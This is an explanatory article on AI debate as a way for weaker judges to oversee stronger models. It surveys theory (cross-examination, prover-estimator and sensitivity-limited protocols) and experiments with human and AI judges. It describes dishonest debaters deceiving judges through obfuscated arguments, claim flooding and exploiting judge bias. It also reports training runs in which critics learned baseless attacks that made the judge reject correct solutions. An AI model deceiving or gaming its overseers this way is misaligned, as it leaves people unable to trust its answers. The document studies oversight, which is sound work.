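In the physics debates, cross-examination meant questioning a copy of the opponent about an earlier statement. In debate theory, the term also covers a simpler rule in which one debater writes out a whole argument, the other points to a single step, and the judge checks that step.

The basic version uses a circuit, which is a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Everyone knows how the circuit is wired. Alice says its final output is 0, and Bob says it is 1.

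1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or to the final gate if Alice's own figures make it 1.
3. The judge looks only at that gate. Bob wins if his complaint is correct, and otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice has written that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 outputs 1, she loses. She must have made an error if her answer is false, since correct gates would have led to the correct answer. When her answer is true and she has written every gate correctly, Bob has no error to point to.

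### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure how much of a debate the judge has to read. Let f be a function that turns an input x of n bits into a 0 or a 1. One debater argues that f(x) = 0 and the other that f(x) = 1, and they take turns writing messages. The Debate Query Complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the messages combined, for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict against any opponent. The length of the messages doesn't count toward DQC(f).

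Cross-examination shows that

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3,

where "size" is the number of gates in a circuit that computes f. The logarithm is the number of bits Bob needs to name a gate. The other three bits are Alice's values for that gate's output and its two inputs. With 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. An argument twice as long costs the judge one more bit, and one a thousand times as long costs about ten more.

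The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, can look in fewer than 2^ℓ different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge therefore has to read at least log₂ n bits. Choosing at random where to look could save at most three bits, even if the judge is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

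Cross-examination suits an argument in which every step is necessary. In the earlier cost model, however, claim flooding worked best when any one of 60 claims was enough to establish the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe another protocol for this case, adapted from a game in complexity theory. A debater who says that at least one of several claims is true has to choose one and defend it. The debate then depends on Alice's best reason, and Bob has to answer only that one. Choosing among 60 claims takes six bits, and checking the chosen claim takes one more.

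The main theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that Irving and colleagues had shown debate can settle. It states that

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

The "/poly" means that the computer may also use a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the input. In the proof that a logarithmic number of bits is enough, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate, whose verdict may take a long calculation to work out. Alice then writes out that calculation, Bob points to an error in it, and the judge checks that one step. In the proof of the other direction, a judge who reads a·log₂ n bits has fewer than nᵃ places to look. The debaters can therefore leave out every round that the judge would never consult, which makes the debate short enough for a polynomial-time judge.

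According to the paper, the judge reads around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem is. That figure is too low for hard problems because O(log n) hides a constant factor. If computing the verdict takes a circuit of n³ gates, the formula gives about 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

However, the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Alice can write out a million gates effortlessly and Bob can see at once which of them is wrong. It limits how much the judge reads but not how much work the honest debater does. If Bob's computing power is limited, he may have to check a million gates to find the one he should object to, and an argument too long for the judge to read can also be too long for him to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a logarithmic amount of reading is still enough when the debaters are limited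 in this way.

### The honest debater's costs

An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), gives a protocol that limits the honest debater's work. If solving the problem without having to convince anyone takes T steps, the honest debater needs O(T log T) steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If T is a million, log₂ T is about 20, so winning the debate takes some constant multiple of 20 times the work of solving the problem. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

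One protocol uses cross-examination and allows for steps that may be questions only a person can answer. Suppose an AI system drafts a long contract. Every passage matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but paying an expert to read the whole document for each training example would be too expensive. So the debaters predict what a person would say about each passage, and the judge asks a real person only about the passage in dispute.

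People often disagree about such questions, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. In the paper's example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. Bob can accept this estimate or stop the debate. If he stops it, the judge asks a number of people whether they see a clear flaw, and Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to three-quarters.

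This version works only if small errors in the estimates have a limited effect on the result. An average of many people's answers meets this condition, but a result that depends on whether an odd number of people said yes does not, because one changed answer reverses it. The paper measures this sensitivity as K, and the number of human judgements grows with K². The constants in the proof are far too large for practical use, since taken literally they require about 20 million answers to the disputed question when K is 1.

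A more basic limitation is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, for software, she would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Bob then has time to look for the flaw by checking everything. The physics team had wanted to avoid writing out whole arguments by expanding only the disputed part, which made obfuscated arguments possible.

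### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate, which again expands only the disputed part. Under the older rules, Bob had to choose which of Alice's claims to attack, and he lost if he couldn't find the false one. In the new protocol, Bob only estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to find a mistake in his estimates.

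Alice starts the debate by giving an answer, and Bob estimates the chance that it is right. In each round, Alice splits the current claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives probabilities for those. Alice gains points if his earlier estimate for the current claim conflicts with the new ones and she correctly said whether it was too high or too low. She loses points if she got the direction wrong. She then chooses one of the smaller claims for the next round. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late can still recover her earlier losses.

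Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten claims. The answer depends on all ten being true, but exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so his estimates are consistent with his view that the answer is wrong. Alice has to choose a claim that he has misjudged, but nine times out of ten she will pick a true one, on which he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that claim into ten more, he can give each a 99 per cent chance and be off by only one point, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't find herself.

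As in the physics debates, a dishonest Bob can say the same about ten claims that are all true. The protocol therefore favours honest provers only if their arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's estimate for each claim is off by at most ε, the chance that the claims lead to the wrong conclusion is at most ρε. The ten-claim argument has a ρ of 10, since errors of 10 percentage points can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. An argument has a lower ρ if plenty of separate evidence supports its conclusion.

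Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare a dishonest prover to a programmer who submits one giant function for review. The function is probably full of bugs, and the reviewer can express low confidence in it even though neither of them can say where the bugs are. An honest programmer can respond with enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if any single test proves little. A programmer whose code is correct but hard to test will lose, because the protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false.

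The main theorem in the paper's first version had an error because of how the paper defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The guarantee still holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may be wrong about a particular one. It also requires Bob's strategy to be adapted to Alice's. The proof shows that a good strategy exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires knowing the true answers.

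The size of the program that the proof gives Bob also depends heavily on how many claims Alice may make in each round. With q claims, it grows with 2³ᵠ, because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The protocol therefore needs a small fixed limit on claims per round, for the sake of the honest debater as well as the judge.

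### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's argument depends too much on a few claims, in which case she loses, or draws one of her claims at random for the next round. He no longer estimates probabilities.

The main example is a claim that counts as true if a majority of 99 papers support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the more papers Alice says support it, the more of them she must be wrong about. This raises Bob's chance of finding an error by picking one of those papers at random.

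| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest she can be wrong about if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds an error | Sensitivity (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |

The last column shows the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which is the same quantity as the ρ in prover-estimator debate. The debaters agree on an upper limit for it in advance. With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 supporting papers. If only 58 papers support the claim, she loses even though she is right.

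When claims differ in importance, Bob should draw the more important ones more often. He gives each claim a weight so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, ρ. Suppose a conclusion requires claim A and at least two of three other claims, and Alice says that all four are true. An error in A alone would reverse the conclusion, so A needs a weight of 1. Any two errors among the other claims would also reverse it, so each of those needs a weight of a half. The sum is 2.5, so Bob draws A 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent of the time. If the conclusion is false, he has at least a 40 per cent chance of drawing a false claim. With equal probabilities, he would catch an error in A only a quarter of the time.

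These weights also keep Alice from benefiting from padding, provided the debaters agree on how the statements bear on the conclusion. In the earlier cost model, a decisive lie hidden among 59 true but harmless statements usually escaped random checks. With weights, if the conclusion doesn't depend on the harmless statements, their weight is zero and Bob goes straight to the decisive one. If Alice argues that the conclusion needs all 60 statements, ρ is 60 and she loses because her argument is too sensitive.

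A full debate repeats the procedure:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q smaller claims and says which are true. Her answers have to support what she said about the current claim, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates ρ for this argument. If it exceeds the limit, Alice loses.
3. Bob draws one of the smaller claims according to the weights, and it becomes the current claim.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the claim that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

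If Alice's original answer is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance in each round of drawing another false claim, so he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ over d rounds. Suppose each claim splits into 99, the limit on ρ is 4 and there are three rounds. The full argument contains 99³ = 970,299 final claims, while the chance of catching Alice in one debate is at least 1 in 64. After 191 debates, the chance of having caught her at least once is at least 95 per cent, and people have judged only 191 claims. With five rounds, reaching the same chance would take about 3,070 debates.

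Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Suppose ρ is at least 4 at every step of a three-round argument. A checker that is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time then needs at least 58 answers (0.9 × 64, rounded up), even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument. This count includes answers that Bob predicts himself, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate. That method could settle this example with a single human judgement, but only after a debater had worked through all 970,299 final claims.

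The new protocol removes two weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. The new protocol's guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they haven't trained any models with it.

### Which arguments are stable enough

A mathematical proof is the clearest case of an argument that isn't stable, because one bad step invalidates it. Splitting a proof in half gives a ρ of only 2, but a proof of 10,000 steps needs 13 or 14 rounds of splitting and therefore about 10,000 debates, which is no less work than checking every step. Barnes made a similar objection in a comment on prover-estimator debate. She wrote that the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, and that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post on obfuscated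 arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and debate the claims that rest on evidence. This seems reasonable for mathematics and parts of software, but it helps less in physics, where a prediction can depend on a long chain of reasoning that nobody has formalised.

According to Brown-Cohen and Irving, stable arguments always exist when a true claim has enough independent evidence. But someone has to decide whether the evidence is independent. If 66 papers support a drug and 30 of them analyse the same faulty data, one mistake in the data cuts the number of supporting papers to 36 and reverses the majority. Alice's argument would pass the sensitivity test because the test treats the papers as separate claims. Bob would still have a good chance of drawing one of the 30, but the judge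 would have to recognise the fault.

Some critics of debate argue that the second debater is unnecessary when a calculation is stable. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They show that a judge can check a single system's work if the result would stay the same even if a small share ε of the human answers were wrong. Of their protocols for this case, the one that needs the fewest answers uses a number proportional to 1/ε, so tolerating errors in 1 per cent of the answers means asking some multiple of 100 questions. However, the whole calculation has to be fixed in advance, whereas a debater can work out the argument during the debate. Chen and colleagues also explain that unstable calculations are hard for a single system to prove because the judge has to check every answer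 if the result depends on all of them being right.

### Agreeing on how claims combine

Every protocol that follows one claim needs a rule for deriving the larger claim from the smaller ones. Li and colleagues assume that everyone accepts this rule at the start and that people can easily check whether Alice has applied it properly. The rule in their example goes by the majority of papers, but a good scientist wouldn't settle a medical question by counting papers, because one large trial can be stronger evidence than 20 small ones. The debaters could give the large trial more weight, but then they would have to agree on how much.

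An honest debater gains nothing from a fair choice among the smaller claims if those claims are the wrong ones to check. Shah's critic raised this problem with the perpetual motion example. Suppose the debaters agree to test whether perpetual motion is possible by picking machines at random and seeing whether they run for ever. The inventor points to the sun, which has produced energy for as long as anyone can remember, and then to other stars. The boss needs to know some physics to see why these don't count. The physics team had met the same difficulty when dishonest debaters made true statements within a misleading framework.

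Li and colleagues also allow the rule to reject any breakdown that is hard to verify, even a correct one, and Alice loses if she proposes such a breakdown. This protects the judge, but an honest debater then needs an argument that is true, stable and easy to follow.

### Relying on the last judgement

When a debate is reduced to one claim, the judge's answer to that claim decides the debate. In the example with 191 debates, an honest Alice never loses if the judge is perfect. If the judge is wrong about 1 per cent of final claims, she has an 85 per cent chance of losing at least one debate, so the judge can't treat a single loss as proof that she lied. Counting her losses would help, but the judge would need more debates to distinguish an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

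Asking three people and taking the majority answer would reduce the error rate from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent, if their mistakes were independent. Alice's chance of an undeserved loss would fall to between 5 and 6 per cent, but this would require 573 judgements. Taking the majority would not remove a bias that people share. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post imagined judges who always find claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice could exploit this, because she writes the claims and chooses which one to pursue. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue, because it could make the answer wrong even if people judged every claim in the argument. He added that people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work, and that many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise automated safety research.

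Irving also confirmed that prover-estimator debate, like the original proposal, needs debaters of similar ability. The October protocol requires less of Bob, who only has to understand the argument's structure and draw a claim, but it still needs someone at the end who can judge that claim correctly.

### Training language models as prover and estimator

Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate with Llama models of one, three and eight billion parameters, all small by current standards. The prover claimed that one answer to a multiple-choice question about a long passage was correct, then split that claim into smaller ones. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the human judge at the end. The estimator learned from every batch of debates to make its probabilities more accurate, while the prover learned only from every fifth batch. This follows the theory, in which the estimator (Bob)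 adapts to the prover (Alice).

Each of the main assumptions failed. The one-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, with no steady improvement. The prover's rewards were mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave almost all of them a probability near 50 per cent even though it could read the passage. The judge was also unreliable, so the rewards were only weakly related to the truth.

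Guan and Hou tried to meet the stability requirement by having the judge check each final claim several times and taking a majority vote. This makes the judge's answer more consistent, but it doesn't make an argument stable, because an argument in which every claim is necessary remains just as sensitive to a single error.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failures were structural, meaning that training doesn't reliably lead models to the honest strategies that are rewarded in theory. Their results don't rule out simpler explanations. Even the largest model had only 120 rounds of training, which took four days, and the debates were too shallow to contain a well-hidden flaw. The prover also barely changed during training, so the results are weak evidence of what the incentives would teach a prover that could learn. Guan and Hou propose making the judge's answers consistent first, then training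 the estimator on its own, and testing hidden flaws only after both steps have worked.

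## Experiments that capped the length of every speech

In most experiments with AI debate, the debaters wrote ordinary prose and the judge read all of it before choosing an answer. The protocols didn't narrow the argument to one claim, but the researchers usually limited each turn to about a paragraph, which left less room for claim flooding.

Many of the questions came from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. One debater defends the right answer and the other defends a tempting wrong one. Both debaters can read the passage, but the judge either can't read it or doesn't have enough time to. This lets an ordinary person act as a judge who knows less than the AI systems.

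The first attempts did not help judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a passage to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not make judges more accurate. The group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

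*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result than the 2022 experiments, with 19 participants, most of them members of New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies, where the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges in the 2022 experiments could skim the passage for 90 seconds, and may have paid little attention to the arguments. The 2023 judges saw only the parts the debaters quoted, but they could also ask questions and prolong the debate, so it isn't clear which change improved the result.

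Language models then replaced the human debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported that human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76, 54 and 48 per cent.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used only AI judges but extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks the results were mixed, with little or no advantage over the judge alone, even for judges somewhat weaker than the debaters.

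### How the limits compare

Two later experiments used similar formats. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate could correct people's mistaken beliefs about science and technology.

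| Experiment | Limit on each debater's turn | Rounds | Order of turns | Who ends the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation | 2.7 on average | Simultaneous openings, then alternating | The judge, who pays a small penalty for each extra round |
| Khan and colleagues | 150 words | 3 | Simultaneous | Fixed in advance |
| Arnesen and colleagues | An instruction to be concise | 2 | Simultaneous | Fixed in advance |
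| Carro and colleagues | 100 words | 3 | Simultaneous | Fixed in advance |

Kenton's team took its rules and prompts from Khan's wherever it could. The three numerical limits are similar, since 750 characters is roughly 125 words. A whole debate in Khan's format has at most 900 words, about a third of what a college finalist in 1990 could say in one eight-minute speech.

Khan and colleagues capped speech length so that judges would see the same amount of text in debate and consultancy, and to reduce AI judges' verbosity bias. Carro and colleagues did so to keep people's attention. Michael and colleagues settled on 750 characters after a pilot, because debaters didn't always use a longer allowance and a shorter one sometimes made it hard to write a coherent argument. They also tried letting debates run until both sides agreed to stop, with no role for the judge. Debaters could then be "baited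 into relitigating the same arguments repeatedly", and judges' basic confusions went unaddressed.

A paragraph can still hold several claims. When Costello and colleagues told a chatbot to be brief, it made about three claims per 100 words. At that rate, a debater could make 13 or 14 claims over a debate under Khan's rules and nine under Carro's. The cap shortens both sides' speeches equally, so it doesn't raise the share of the opponent's claims that the honest debater can answer. It mainly helps the judge, who has few enough claims to think about each one.

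The order of turns also affects which claims go unanswered. In a simultaneous debate, each side sees only what the other wrote in earlier rounds, so neither can answer a claim made in the last round. That round contains a third of each debater's words in a three-round debate and half in a two-round debate. A debater who wanted to flood the debate with claims could save the weakest ones for the last round.

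Michael and colleagues avoided a fixed last round by letting the judge ask for another. They scored the judge by

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who answers 50 per cent at the start scores −1. For a well-calibrated judge, going from 90 to 92 per cent confidence raises the expected score by about 0.07, which just pays for a round. Debaters have to assume that the opponent may get to answer whatever they write, but they can't wear the judge down, because the judge can stop at any time.

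Judges sometimes ended debates too soon. In a third of the debates they judged incorrectly, they had decided after a single round or immediately after changing their minds. Requiring one more round in those cases would give the honest debater a chance to reply.

Michael and colleagues also found that debates were 68 per cent as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds (2.7 to 4.0). The saving in text was smaller because debaters used more of their allowance, writing 1,319 characters per round between them compared with a consultant's 1,004. Multiplying average rounds by average characters per round gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, so debates were about 89 per cent as long in characters.

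### Verified quotations

In the QuALITY debates with hidden passages, Khan and colleagues used software to check whether each quotation appeared in the passage. They marked it as verified or unverified and told judges to trust only verified quotations. Unlike Gish's opponents, who had no such help, the honest debater didn't have to spend any words exposing an invented quotation, so this one kind of false claim took fewer words to refute than to make.

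The check shows only that the quoted words are in the text. In a sample debate from Arnesen and colleagues, two debaters disagree about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling. One says they are missionaries and quotes a woman who hopes to build up "a good-sized community". The other says they want money and quotes a grandfather boasting about the hundred million dollars he made. In the second speeches, each accuses the other of misinterpreting the quotation, and a judge who can't read the story learns little from that.

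The limit on quotation also kept the evidence short. Human debaters revealed an average of 3.5 per cent of the story. Human consultants revealed 5.8 per cent, as they had no opponent whose failure to refute a claim would support it. Human debaters rarely repeated a quotation. When GPT-4 debated instead, 35 per cent of the material it quoted was repetition, and judges were no more accurate in its debates (78 per cent) than in its consultancies (80 per cent). GPT-4 is now obsolete, but its debates show that a cap doesn't stop a debater from padding.

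### Whether judges use the refutations

Arnesen and colleagues trained a separate set of debaters to give only one speech each, and the judge was as accurate with one speech per side as with two. They report that Khan's and Kenton's teams had found the same, and Kenton and colleagues list the number of turns among the changes that had little effect. If judges depend on an opponent to point out flaws, a second round should help, since debaters write their openings simultaneously and can't reply to each other in the first.

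In Khan's format, going from one round to three raises the maximum text from 300 words to 900. The extra text apparently neither helped nor confused the judges. But both sides got the extra words and argued normally, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if a debater used them to flood the debate with claims.

Arnesen and colleagues also separated refutation from the other advantages of hearing two sides, by comparing debate with three kinds of consultancy on 433 QuALITY questions. The debaters and consultants were versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained to persuade a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge had been trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments.

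| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies in the second speeches | 77% |

Debate's advantage over single consultancy was nine percentage points, and seven of those remained when neither side could reply to the other. Most of the advantage came from letting judges see how strong the case for each answer was and compare the two directly.

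Even the remaining two points may not come from refutation, because the debaters and the consultants were trained differently. During training, the debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted. The consultants quoted less, and by the end 98 per cent of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. Most of the debate-trained models also led to more accurate verdicts in one-speech debates, where the judge saw the same format as in double consultancy. Training against an opponent may have taught the models to present better evidence, whether or not anyone refuted it later.

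Small models may be bad at refutation, and Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether the debaters failed to refute each other or the judge failed to benefit. Replies may matter more in debates between skilled people. Michael and colleagues noted that the honest debater had not responded to the opponent in 21 per cent of the human debates that judges got wrong. However, they tagged only those debates, so it is unknown whether honest debaters responded more often when they won. Only one of the wrong verdicts (4 per cent) involved an exchange that even an attentive judge would have found hard to follow.

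If judges mostly compare the two cases and give little weight to replies, claim flooding would work differently from how it works in policy debate. A claim wouldn't gain much from going unanswered, but answering it wouldn't remove its effect either, so giving the honest debater more time to reply would do little good. The honest debater would do better to use the words to present strong evidence for the true answer. This fits the experience of the OpenAI physics team, whose honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate criticising the other side's framing.

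### One hundred words a turn, with no text to quote

Carro and colleagues published their results in October 2026, in an extended version of a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten developments unfamiliar to most people, such as 3D-printed organs and exascale computers. In one pair, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false claim is that it funded exploratory research but gave up because such flights were not viable.

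Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, speaking simultaneously and using at most 100 words each per round. There was no passage to quote and no software to check facts, and human judges were told not to look anything up. Only the judge's own knowledge and the opponent's speech in the next round could expose a made-up fact. In the supersonic debate, the honest debater points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the dishonest one replies that a government can't ban something that "doesn't functionally exist".

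The dishonest debater did face one restriction, which was that every argument had to fit a general claim, in this case that nobody has developed reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues added this rule to stop the two debaters from drifting towards the same position, but it also prevented a dishonest debater from switching to a more convenient one. A similar restriction had helped the honest debater in the original digit experiment.

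The study collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. The main result comes from the 92 people who each read one debate and judged its claims. Before reading, 41.3 per cent chose the true claim, and afterwards 57.6 per cent did (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched from the false claim to the true one, and four the other way.

Most of the improvement came from the 45 people who began with a false general belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, while the others' rose from 62 to 70 per cent. After debate, the accuracy of all 92 people together was 57.6 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, with a 95 per cent interval of about 47 to 68 per cent.

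The 80 participants in the consultancy condition became no more accurate, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The comparison with debate is somewhat uneven because the consultancy group started ten points higher, which left it less room to improve. The consultant also had the same 100 words per turn as a single debater, so people in the debate condition could read up to twice as much argument. Michael's and Khan's teams had doubled the consultant's allowance to prevent this.

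In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Combining judges looked more promising. When the researchers afterwards put human verdicts into groups of three and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

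For AI judges, the effect of the same debates depended on the model. These are the results when the researchers didn't instruct the judge to hold any particular belief:

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
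| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the debate could add little. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would also explain why Khan's AI judges gained so much, since they couldn't have had the answers beforehand.

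The small models did badly largely because of the order in which they read the arguments. Llama was right 83 per cent of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42 per cent when it came second. Gemma's figures were 68 and 27 per cent. A judge this sensitive to order can go wrong on six paragraphs of 100 words, even when no one is trying to overwhelm it.

The researchers also instructed some AI judges to start from a true or a false belief. When the belief was false, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. Making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right.

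Carro and colleagues warn that their debaters argued for assigned claims, so the results describe average performance. A system free to choose its own claims might look for the ones a particular judge is most likely to get wrong. The researchers also wrote the claims themselves and did not have experts verify them.

### A test with a debater who floods

These experiments don't show that an honest debater can win against a flood of claims, because nobody told the dishonest debater to flood and the limits allowed only a handful of claims per turn. They also don't show that the limits are why debate helped judges. Khan's consultancies had the same 900-word maximum as the debates, yet AI judges of the consultancies were right only 54 per cent of the time. Parrish's debates were also short, and they did not help judges.

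The best indirect evidence comes from Khan and colleagues, who made debaters more persuasive by generating multiple versions of each statement, sometimes 16 or more, and using the one preferred by a model standing in for the judge. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. If packing a statement with false claims had been the easiest way to win, this selection should have favoured it. But every version had to fit into 150 words, and selecting among drafts creates a much weaker incentive than training. In later training runs, critics learned to make baseless attacks, and Google DeepMind limited its critics' word counts during training.

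A direct test would use the same questions, debaters and judges, and change only the word limit and the dishonest debater's instructions. The limit could be 50, 150 or 1,350 words per turn. At each limit, the dishonest debater would argue normally in half the debates and make as many separate claims as possible in the other half. At three claims per 100 words, a flooding debater would make four or five claims over three rounds with the 50-word limit, 13 or 14 with the 150-word limit and about 120 with the 1,350-word limit.

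Detecting a fall in accuracy from 88 to 78 per cent would take about 220 debates in each of the six conditions, or 1,320 in all. That is about three times the 413 debates and consultancies that Michael and colleagues collected, but AI debaters could write the new debates quickly. Most of the effort would go into human judging, which took more than a thousand hours in Khan's study.

The results would help show who was running out of time or attention. If flooding reduced accuracy only when turns were long, the likely cause would be the number of claims the judge had to deal with, since the share left unanswered would be about the same at every length. A cap would then be a good remedy. If flooding reduced accuracy equally at every length, a cap would offer little protection.

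Giving the honest debater ten times as many words in some debates would test whether complete answers help or whether the number of claims sways the judge regardless. In other debates, the honest debater should flood the judge with claims. If judges then became more accurate, they would be rewarding volume, and would do the same for a liar. Researchers should run the whole test with and without verified quotations, because software that checks each quotation can easily stop a flood of invented ones.

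## Training runs in which the critic learned baseless attacks

Most of the AI debaters in those experiments followed instructions and were not trained to win. Reinforcement learning can train a model to win. The model debates the same question several times, the judge gives a verdict each time, and a program adjusts the model to write more of whatever did better than average.

Suppose the judge accepts the proposed solution in two of eight debates. The proposer, who wrote the solutions, gets 1 point for each of those two debates and 0 for the others, an average of 0.25. Training then makes the proposer more likely to write as it did in the two accepted debates and less likely to write as it did in the other six. The critic, whose task is to attack the solution, gets the opposite points, so training makes it more likely to repeat attacks like its six successful ones. Training doesn't change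 the judge, and the calculation doesn't take into account whether a solution was right.

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters and assigned each one an answer, so training could change how the models argued but not which answer they gave.

### A critic for competition mathematics

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, let the proposer find its own answers to the harder questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B was both proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. In other runs, the Qwen model was also the judge, and at the start of training it could almost always tell a right solution from a wrong one.

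In the two-turn protocol, the proposer gives a solution, the critic responds and the judge decides. The four-turn protocol adds a reply from the proposer and a final statement from the critic. For comparison, the team trained one proposer without a critic (a consultancy) and another on the answer key. Training on the answer key should give about the best result that training can achieve. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

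The proposer's accuracy on new questions rose under all four methods. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate did better than consultancy and worse than the answer key. With the Qwen judge, the four methods were hard to tell apart.

The judge's verdicts, however, became much less accurate after the first 50 steps of the four-turn run with Llama, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge declined in the same way, but more slowly and by less.

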